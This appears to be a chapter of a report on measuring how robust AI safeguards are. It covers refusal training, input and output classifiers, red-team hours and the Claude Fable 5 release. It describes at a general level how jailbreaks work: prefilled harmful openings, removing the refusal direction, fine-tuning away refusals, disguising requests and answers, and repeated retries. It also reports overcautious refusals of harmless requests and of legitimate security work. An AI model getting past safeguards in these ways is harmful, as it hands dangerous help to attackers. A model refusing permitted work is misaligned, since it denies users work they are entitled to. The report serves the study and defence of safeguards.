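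A burglar also has to attack a lock in person, so he makes noise, can carry only so many tools, and risks arrest for as long as he stays. This helps explain why Blaze (2005), in *The second sincerest form of flattery*, could describe locks and safes as often failing more gradually and predictably than computer systems. Someone attacking a chatbot may be in another country, running thousands of automated attempts from several accounts. The developer can impose some of the difficulty a burglar faces by checking identities, limiting repeated attempts and closing accounts, but only if it recognises the attempts as an attack.

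## Testing refusal training

After refusal training, the same weights hold both a model's dangerous ability and its habit of declining to use it. A safe's lock, by contrast, is separate from the valuables inside, so a locksmith can replace it without touching them. Researchers have spent several years testing how robust the refusals are.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the likely ones. Refusal training shifts these probabilities, first towards the replies in the developer's examples and then towards the answers that human or AI judges prefer.

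Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that a model can do well in refusal training by learning little more than how to begin its replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, began 96 percent of its replies to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests, but to as little as 2 percent when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase. They also compared the two versions at each position in a harmful answer and found that safety training had changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens far more than for the rest.

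Suppose training cuts a model's chance of starting a harmful answer from 90 percent to 1 percent, but the model still finishes 95 percent of those it starts. A tester who simply asks will get a harmful answer just under 1 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.95). Someone who finds a way past the opening will get one 95 percent of the time. The measured effect was similar but smaller. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42 percent of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57 percent when 40 were.

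Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example replies don't naturally write ones that start to help with a crime and then decline. And once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a bad start for the judges to mark down.

### One direction or several

A running model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat a pattern in those numbers as a direction, much as north-east is a combination of north and east. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction that controlled refusal in each of the 13 openly released chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion weights. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits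 of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly weakened the models' other abilities. So someone with access to the weights can remove the habit of refusing and keep the ability, even though both depend on the same weights.

The 2024 result was probably too simple about the mechanism of refusal, but later corrections don't make refusal robust. *Minionese* (2026) describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. A jailbreak may therefore suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which a defender with access to the model's internal state could detect with a probe. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its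 own direction, although they shared a common core. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place.

### Attempts to make refusal deeper

To address this, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The attack success rate fell from 42 to 3 percent when the answer began with five harmful tokens, and from 57 to under 5 percent when it began with 40. On one set of requests, the success rate of an automated search for jailbreak wordings fell from 66 to 19 percent. That is a large improvement for a simple change, but one success in five is still far too many if a single answer could do serious harm.

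Other researchers have extended the idea. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes Decoupled Refusal Training, which teaches a model to switch to refusing at any point in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and most of the gain persisted deep into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead uses the model's own recognition of harm. In its experiments, this signal grew clearer as a harmful answer got longer, provided the developer inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the model's internal state there.

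*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of training refusal on three small open models. The aim was refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce general ability, and can be corrected by the developer with small edits. No method achieved all three. Making refusal easy to correct is also a risk when the weights are public, because an edit that is easy for the developer may be easy for everyone else.

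### What outside testers found

A model with a high refusal rate can still answer many of the requests it refused once they are reworded. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of two GPT-4-series models, measured refusal rates above 94 percent. The experimenters then reworded the refused requests slightly without changing their meaning, and the models answered at least one rewording of about a third of them. Rewording often changed the outcome for requests for text such as ransomware notes, but never for requests for working malware.

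Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7 percent chance of success, so a test with one attempt per request would make the same safeguard look about 93 percent effective. After 50 attempts, the attacker's chance of success would be about 97 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and some requests may never work, but any success rate still needs to be reported with the number of attempts.

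The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they examined, although this took from minutes to hours of expert time. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences. Many of these systems also had classifiers, so the results don't isolate the effect of refusal training.

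A test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closer to doing so. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, so the model's trained refusals were the only safeguard. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

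The habit of refusing therefore seems to depend heavily on how a request sounds. GLM-5.2's willingness isn't entirely a failure, since security engineers also build exploits to check how serious a flaw is. But an attacker has no reason to announce bad intentions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a separate evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both good and harmful uses.

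### When anyone can download the model

On a hosted service, brittle refusal training is one of several safeguards. Once a developer publishes the weights, it is the only safeguard left in the model, and users can remove it.

Further training quickly undoes refusal training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates to the weights its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 88 percent. They also designed a training method that keeps the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens close to their original values, which kept the rate below 5 percent after a similar attack. A company that lets customers retrain a hosted model could use this method because the company runs the training, but someone with a private copy can choose a different one.

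UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the task a few times was enough to get it to comply. UK AISI considers the risk from releasing a dangerous model irreversible. Filtering the training data may help. UK AISI found this effective for protein models, though further training may undo its effect.

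How much this matters depends on what open models can do. If they were ten years behind, their missing safeguards would be a small worry. The 2026 estimates are in months:

| Source | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| **UK AISI, July** | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| **Epoch AI, October** | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| **Epoch AI, May** | General ability | 4 months on average |

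Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its measurements show the gap narrowing. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the general gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public tests may understate the gap if developers trained open models on similar questions.

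Because of these gaps, a classifier that reliably keeps a hosted model's hacking skill from attackers may do so for only about half a year before an open model offers something similar. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the next leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It scored 32 percent on a test of exploit development, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't block offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Anyone with a downloaded model and a modest budget can therefore exploit this patch gap, which browser makers have worked to shorten.

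Developers can at least test for this before release. For OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), researchers trained the company's open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI placed below its "High" risk level for biology. This kind of test is a much better basis than a refusal rate for deciding whether to release a model, because it assumes that the refusals will be removed.

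### What refusal training is still good for

Most people who ask a chatbot for something harmful are not skilled attackers, and many will presumably give up when it declines. Refusal training stops them without the developer having to run a second system on every request, because the refusal comes from the model's ordinary computation. Even GLM-5.2 refused most people who stated a malicious purpose, without a classifier.

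People who get past a refusal may receive a worse answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*, using harmless questions that are easy to mark. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers. In another test, they relied on the model's existing refusals and rewrote school arithmetic to sound criminal, so that "1 + 1" became a question about bombs. They used a matching set of questions about unicorns to check that the odd wording wasn't itself making the answers worse.

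The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

(accuracy without refusal training − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ accuracy without refusal training

Refused questions don't count towards the accuracy of jailbroken answers. One jailbreak had a tax of 91 percent on school mathematics, reducing the model's accuracy from 94 percent to about 8 percent. In one case a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but gave an answer of 7 kilograms when the right answer was 20. Somebody following instructions with similar mistakes might get nowhere, or get hurt.

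But the tax varied widely between jailbreaks, and some had almost none. A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict its tax. An attacker who can compare methods will choose one with a low tax.

The protection also seems to weaken as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33 percent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost under 8 percent and still did better than Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did without a jailbreak. Under the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only 2 percent.

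Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared three sizes of Meta's Llama. The jailbreaks may explain the difference, because most of those in the later study disguised the request in a code that weaker models often failed to decode. Jailbreaks still reduced performance more on harder tasks. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent of its performance on average, so the jailbreak tax may offer more protection against long projects than against single questions. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, nonetheless advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. This is sensible, since the best attacks reduce performance so little.

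### What a tester should record

A single refusal rate leaves out most of what a buyer or regulator needs to know. Like a lock's rating, it should come with a measure of the effort each successful attack took, including the number of attempts and whether the method was already public.

Testers should also report results separately for each topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) says that breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, a difference that an average would hide. Within each topic, testers should make requests both with and without a stated bad purpose, since GLM-5.2 behaved so differently in the two cases. They should record refusals of harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

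Accounting for the accuracy of answers can reverse the ranking of two jailbreaks. Suppose a model gets 94 percent of questions right when it doesn't refuse. Jailbreak A gets answers to 99 out of 100 requests but reduces the model's accuracy by 91 percent (its jailbreak tax), while jailbreak B gets answers to only 20 but doesn't reduce accuracy. A yields about 8 correct answers (99 × 0.94 × 0.09) and B about 19 (20 × 0.94). A test that counted only refusals would rate A as about five times as dangerous, even though B gives an attacker more than twice as many correct answers and far fewer wrong ones to sort through.

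It is hard to judge whether an answer to a dangerous request is correct, because the marker has to be an expert. As a partial substitute, CAISI scored how much relevant detail each answer contained, separately from whether the model complied. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But a detailed answer can still be wrong, so testers who can't check dangerous answers directly should also apply the same jailbreaks to harmless questions of similar difficulty and measure accuracy.

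## Testing input and output classifiers

Developers add classifiers where refusal training falls short. Anthropic has run the most detailed public tests of them, using a design it calls a constitutional classifier. Two of its studies, from January 2025 and January 2026, describe how its researchers built successive versions and how hard they were for people to break.

### From written rules to a threshold

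The work begins with a constitution, a list in ordinary English of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. For a classifier against chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic listed explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and purifying restricted chemicals as blocked. Without the allowed entries, the classifier might learn to flag anything related to chemistry.

A classifier also needs many examples, and real conversations about making nerve agents are rare. The researchers therefore had a language model without refusal training write questions and answers on every topic in the constitution. Another model removed any refusals. Each example came from a known topic, so it already had the right label.

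Software then produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers added harmless questions from contractors to give the classifier plenty of examples of ordinary use.

They trained two language models on this material. The input classifier reads a request and predicts whether it should be blocked. It also learns to block requests in which a user tries to set up a code with the model, like the two friends' code in the postcard example.

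After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. If an answer opens with a page of safety advice and then moves on to a dangerous recipe, the estimate should stay low during the advice and rise as the recipe begins. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Choosing the thresholds is the last step. Suppose a chemistry student's question scores 0.60 and a disguised request for a weapon scores 0.70. A threshold of 0.65 separates them, but it would also block another student's question that scored 0.68. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

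### A strict prototype and a practical successor

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype against human attackers and a later version against machine-generated attacks. Accounts of the study often combine the two sets of results, which makes the system look better than it did in either test.

For the human test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. Of those invited, 183 actively took part over two months. They had to get a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers told them how the system was built and usually let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

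None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The company says the effort took more than 3,000 hours. Its best estimate was 4,720, with an uncertainty range of 3,242 to 7,417.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how this would affect someone with a long project. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assumed an attacker had a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and an attacker who is missing one step can try again or look for it elsewhere. I take the result as a reason to test long projects directly rather than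 as an estimate of the protection.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the human test showed that a very strict filter is hard to beat, but didn't show whether a usable one would be.

For the later version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested this version on questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 86 percent of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without classifiers, and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training, so 86 percent is not the success rate of a typical attempt.

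The later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That increase is about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be due to chance. This version also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so the increase for chemists is larger than the average over all users.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a protected Claude. This time the test used eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

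The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it learned. Even so, an outsider broke the design within a week, although a stricter version had withstood thousands of hours of testing.

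### Reading the answer with the question

Further testing of the 2025 design exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier might not flag because it was not given the request.

Both methods made the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, of which it normally answered 74.2 percent correctly. Its score fell to 32.3 percent under one attack of this kind and 49 percent under another, jailbreak taxes of 56 and 34 percent. The researchers took the gap between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could find methods with a still lower tax.

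They responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request as the model writes. The existing input classifier already did this well, so they did not need to train a new one. But the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, and the system cost about 50 percent more to run than the 2025 design.

To reduce running costs, the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to a larger one, which decided whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little extra computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the small classifier can be set to flag exchanges more readily. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier.

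The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe on the protected model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one openly available model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

One odd word can produce a high score, so a probe that reacted to single tokens would raise constant false alarms. The researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that only a sustained signal counted. They also adjusted the training so that the probe wasn't penalised for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer. The probe did about as well as the larger classifier on recorded attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. In the final design, it passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted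 average of the two scores to decide whether to block them.

Red-teamers attacked all four designs, including the one from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack method got a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Fastest discovery | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
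|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output classifiers** | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | Under 30 hours | 100 | 0.073% |
| **Exchange classifier** | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | Under 30 hours | 150 | 0.038% |
| **Two stages** | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | Under 30 hours | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| **Probe and classifier** | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 hours | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The last design is about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier and 29 times cheaper than the 2025 design. If the 2025 design added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1 percent, which is low enough for a developer to run it on every conversation.

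The new designs reduced refusals less than the usual comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the earlier study's 0.38 percent, but its rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came before the new designs, two of which refused slightly less than the final one.

The gain in robustness is harder to establish because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final design were no better than the two-stage one, they would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries (198,000 × 5 ÷ 569,000), and they would find one or none about half the time. Even if it were no better than the 2025 design, they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The fastest discovery is also a poor basis for comparison, since the quickest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than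 a single one.

The test conditions also changed. For the last two designs, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave red-teamers practice questions with the marking schemes. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer designs. The final design is probably at least as robust as the others, and it uses far less compute.

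### Hours and dollars from outside testers

Tests by a developer's own programme don't show whether outsiders would do better. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier system took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method.

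That is a fortyfold increase in half a year, in the area that developers defend most heavily. UK AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards, including classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Other companies had not kept up. In his talk on the institute's testing, Davies said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others' took about five hours.

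A test of hacking safeguards in April 2026 produced a similar figure. The Decoder reported that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself. Besides refusal training, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists a conversation monitor and enforcement against individual accounts as defences against such requests. After the test, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

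OpenAI added more classifiers that summer. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive topics and can stop an answer midway. They appear to serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's probes. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI says the search found some, and that the company extended its safeguards to cover them.

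According to the system card, the new safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. That figure doesn't measure how much harder the safeguards are to beat, because a developer can block far more activity just by lowering the threshold for blocking. OpenAI concedes that the stricter settings get in the way of honest users, who can retry on a less capable model.

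OpenAI's jailbreak tests measure how often the model itself refuses requests, not how well the company's classifiers work. In the hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the earlier family. These scores help indicate what happens when an attacker gets past the classifiers, but not how often that occurs.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured how much it costs to attack AI models. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, had software recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to models from four companies under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker with this software could find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. The researchers found none for GPT-5.6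 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

Measuring cost instead of hours reduces the effect of differences in testers' skill, because the same software attacks every model. But the software represents an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, FAR.AI found ten times as many universal jailbreaks when someone with expertise guided the search. $14,000 is also small compared with the budget of a government or a criminal group. Attacks adapted to a particular defence can do better than recombinations of old attacks, and in February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

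### How much 1,700 clean hours can prove

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final Anthropic design without finding a universal jailbreak. Even so, the average time needed to find one could be much shorter than that.

Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in N hours is e^(−rN), which shrinks as r increases. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would make this chance less than 5 percent. The chance is 5 percent when rN is very close to 3, so the highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/N. They call this the rule of three.

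With N rounded to 1,700 hours, the limit is 3/1,700, or one universal jailbreak per 567 hours. At that rate the red-teamers would have found three on average, but they would still have had a 5 percent chance of finding none. A hundred people each spending ten hours a week would reach 567 hours in four days. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a test of this length can't establish that. To rule out rates above one per 10,000 hours, red-teamers would need 30,000 hours without a success.

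Participants in the 2025 public challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the final design were as easy to break as the one tested in that challenge, 1,736 hours of testing would produce no universal jailbreak about 63 percent of the time. Finding none is therefore hardly any evidence that the new design is stronger. A buyer comparing the two designs would learn more from the high-risk vulnerabilities, which red-teamers found more often, though those numbers are also small.

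### Whose hours they were

The rule of three assumes that every hour of work has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for light bulbs burning out in a factory test, but less reasonable for people attacking a classifier, because they learn as they go.

The exchange classifier shows why it matters how testing hours are divided. The person who found its one universal jailbreak reported spending 100 hours on it. In the 2025 human test, 183 people spent a total of about 4,720 hours, or 26 hours each on average. If a jailbreak needs 100 hours of continuous work by one person, a test like that could easily miss it, while 47 people working 100 hours each, for nearly the same total, might find it several times.

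All four successes in the public challenge came in the last two days, which suggests that people learned too. But Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, and these may have attracted stronger participants or persuaded people to continue.

Skill makes an even larger difference. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack. At its experts' rate of one universal jailbreak every seven hours, a 1,700-hour test would have produced more than 240. Some of the gap between that figure and the actual result must come from differences between the systems, but the two-stage design provides a closer comparison. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak in it, while expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

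The number of hours is uncertain. Anthropic estimated it by dividing the day into five-minute periods and counting those in which each person used the system. This misses time spent thinking or practising on another model, and it counts a full five minutes when somebody sends one message. Anthropic corrected the 2025 estimate using participants' own reports, but its upper limit was still more than twice its lower limit.

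### What counts as breaking in

Testers also have to define success, and a small change in the definition can turn a perfect result into a poor one. The first two rows below come from the 2025 human test and the last two from the 2026 test of the final design.

| What one method had to achieve | Successes |
|---|---|
| **All ten questions, with half the detail** | None |
| **More than six of ten questions, with half the detail** | Nine reports |
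| **All eight questions, with half the detail** | None |
| **More than five of eight questions, with half the detail** | One |

Under the looser definition, the 2026 test had one success. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 4.74, and the highest rate that the test can't rule out rises from one success per 567 hours to about one per 360 hours. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the requests in an area, so one that got answers to seven of eight questions would be universal by its standard but not by Anthropic's.

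Requiring more detail in an answer can make the classifiers look stronger. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report in the 2025 test answered more than five of the ten questions. Some participants had earned their marks by giving very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points, or by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. The researchers think many such answers would have been much less useful to a criminal than their scores suggested.

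One apparent universal jailbreak in that test did not count because a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Excluding it makes sense in a study of classifiers, since the classifier had worked. But customers rely on the whole system, and an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. Anthropic later concluded from its own experience that bugs in the surrounding software can be as effective as jailbreaks.

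### Turning red-team hours into a rating

The 30 minutes in a TL-30 rating refer to one attack on one safe by skilled testers. The 1,736 hours aren't comparable, because they add up the work of many people, most of whom presumably never came close to succeeding. If 100 amateurs each spent 17 hours on the same safe and none of them opened it, that wouldn't show that the safe could resist skilled testers for 1,700 hours.

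The closest equivalent to a safe's rating is the time the fastest successful attacker needed. For Anthropic's final design, that attacker took 30 hours to find a method that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. In UK AISI's comparison of two systems, an expert found a universal jailbreak in 10 minutes for one and about seven hours for the other. These times look much closer to how long a good safe resists attack than to the years a sandbox flaw can stay hidden.

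Times measured for classifiers are still less dependable than a safe's rating. UL can repeat a test on an identical safe with the same tools and expect a similar time, but red-teamers who have broken a classifier already know how to do it again. A new team may be lucky or unlucky with its first idea, so a single measured time could be far from the average. A developer may also change a classifier's threshold the week after the test, whereas a safe stays the same. A rating in hours should therefore include the date and the version of the system, and the developer should have the system tested again after any change that could weaken it.

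## Judging a real release: Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave access only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its flaw-finding programme. Two months later, it sold a similarly capable model to anyone with an account. That model still had the dangerous skills, but Anthropic had built stronger safeguards and judged them sufficient for release.

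The new model came out on 9 June under two names. Claude Fable 5, released to the general public, had all the safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also describes a planned version for selected life scientists, with biology and chemistry unlocked but hacking still blocked. Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched both models off in response to a US government order.

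### The evidence at launch

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable's cybersecurity classifiers. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success rule out only rates above about one per 333 hours.

UK AISI got further. The launch announcement says only that the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds details from Anthropic's model card. The institute had a jailbreak for single question-and-answer exchanges within hours, and within days it had extended the method to longer tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself. Anthropic continued to say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not think this one was broad enough to count.

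The bounty hours are somewhat reassuring about casual misuse, but UK AISI's testing should get more weight if the worry is a foreign government, because its testers are a better stand-in for a skilled and well-funded attacker. In the model card, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is probably right for most people, but it sounds generous given how much progress a good team made in days.

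The other launch tests are weaker evidence. With its classifiers on, Fable made no progress on hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, so the test measured how much they cover rather than how hard they are to evade. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none. Anthropic also let an automated attacker work for 400 turns, going back or starting again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted better than earlier models, though most of these tasks were very simple. On realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak.

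0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* compares three generations of Claude. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. It tested Fable for only a few days, so 11 is a minimum and the shorter test explains some of the drop. But the drop is large enough to suggest that many familiar tricks had stopped working.

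### Who met the false alarms

Anthropic's early data show that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never fell back to the weaker model. The company says customers in those sessions got effectively the same performance as Mythos 5.

This average can hide much higher fallback rates in particular professions. Suppose biologists and security engineers account for one session in 25, and all of their sessions fall back. The overall rate would be 4 percent, so Anthropic's figure would be correct, but Fable would be useless to both professions. There were early signs of this pattern. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security writer describes asking Fable for recent research on jailbreaks and getting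 Opus instead.

At least these users knew what had happened. Anthropic also limited Fable's help with building advanced AI models, and at first it planned to hide that switch from users. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reports that the company changed its mind after complaints. Hiding the switch would have made false alarms much harder to measure, because a customer who got a poor answer couldn't have told whether the model had failed or a classifier had triggered the switch.

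### How the safety margin works

Fable's high rate of fallback was partly deliberate. Anthropic gave it a much wider safety margin (the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks) than any earlier model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to tell apart:

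| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
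| **Benign use** | Debugging, installing patches, security training | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of what falls in it, but a classifier can't always distinguish a low-risk request from a high-risk one.

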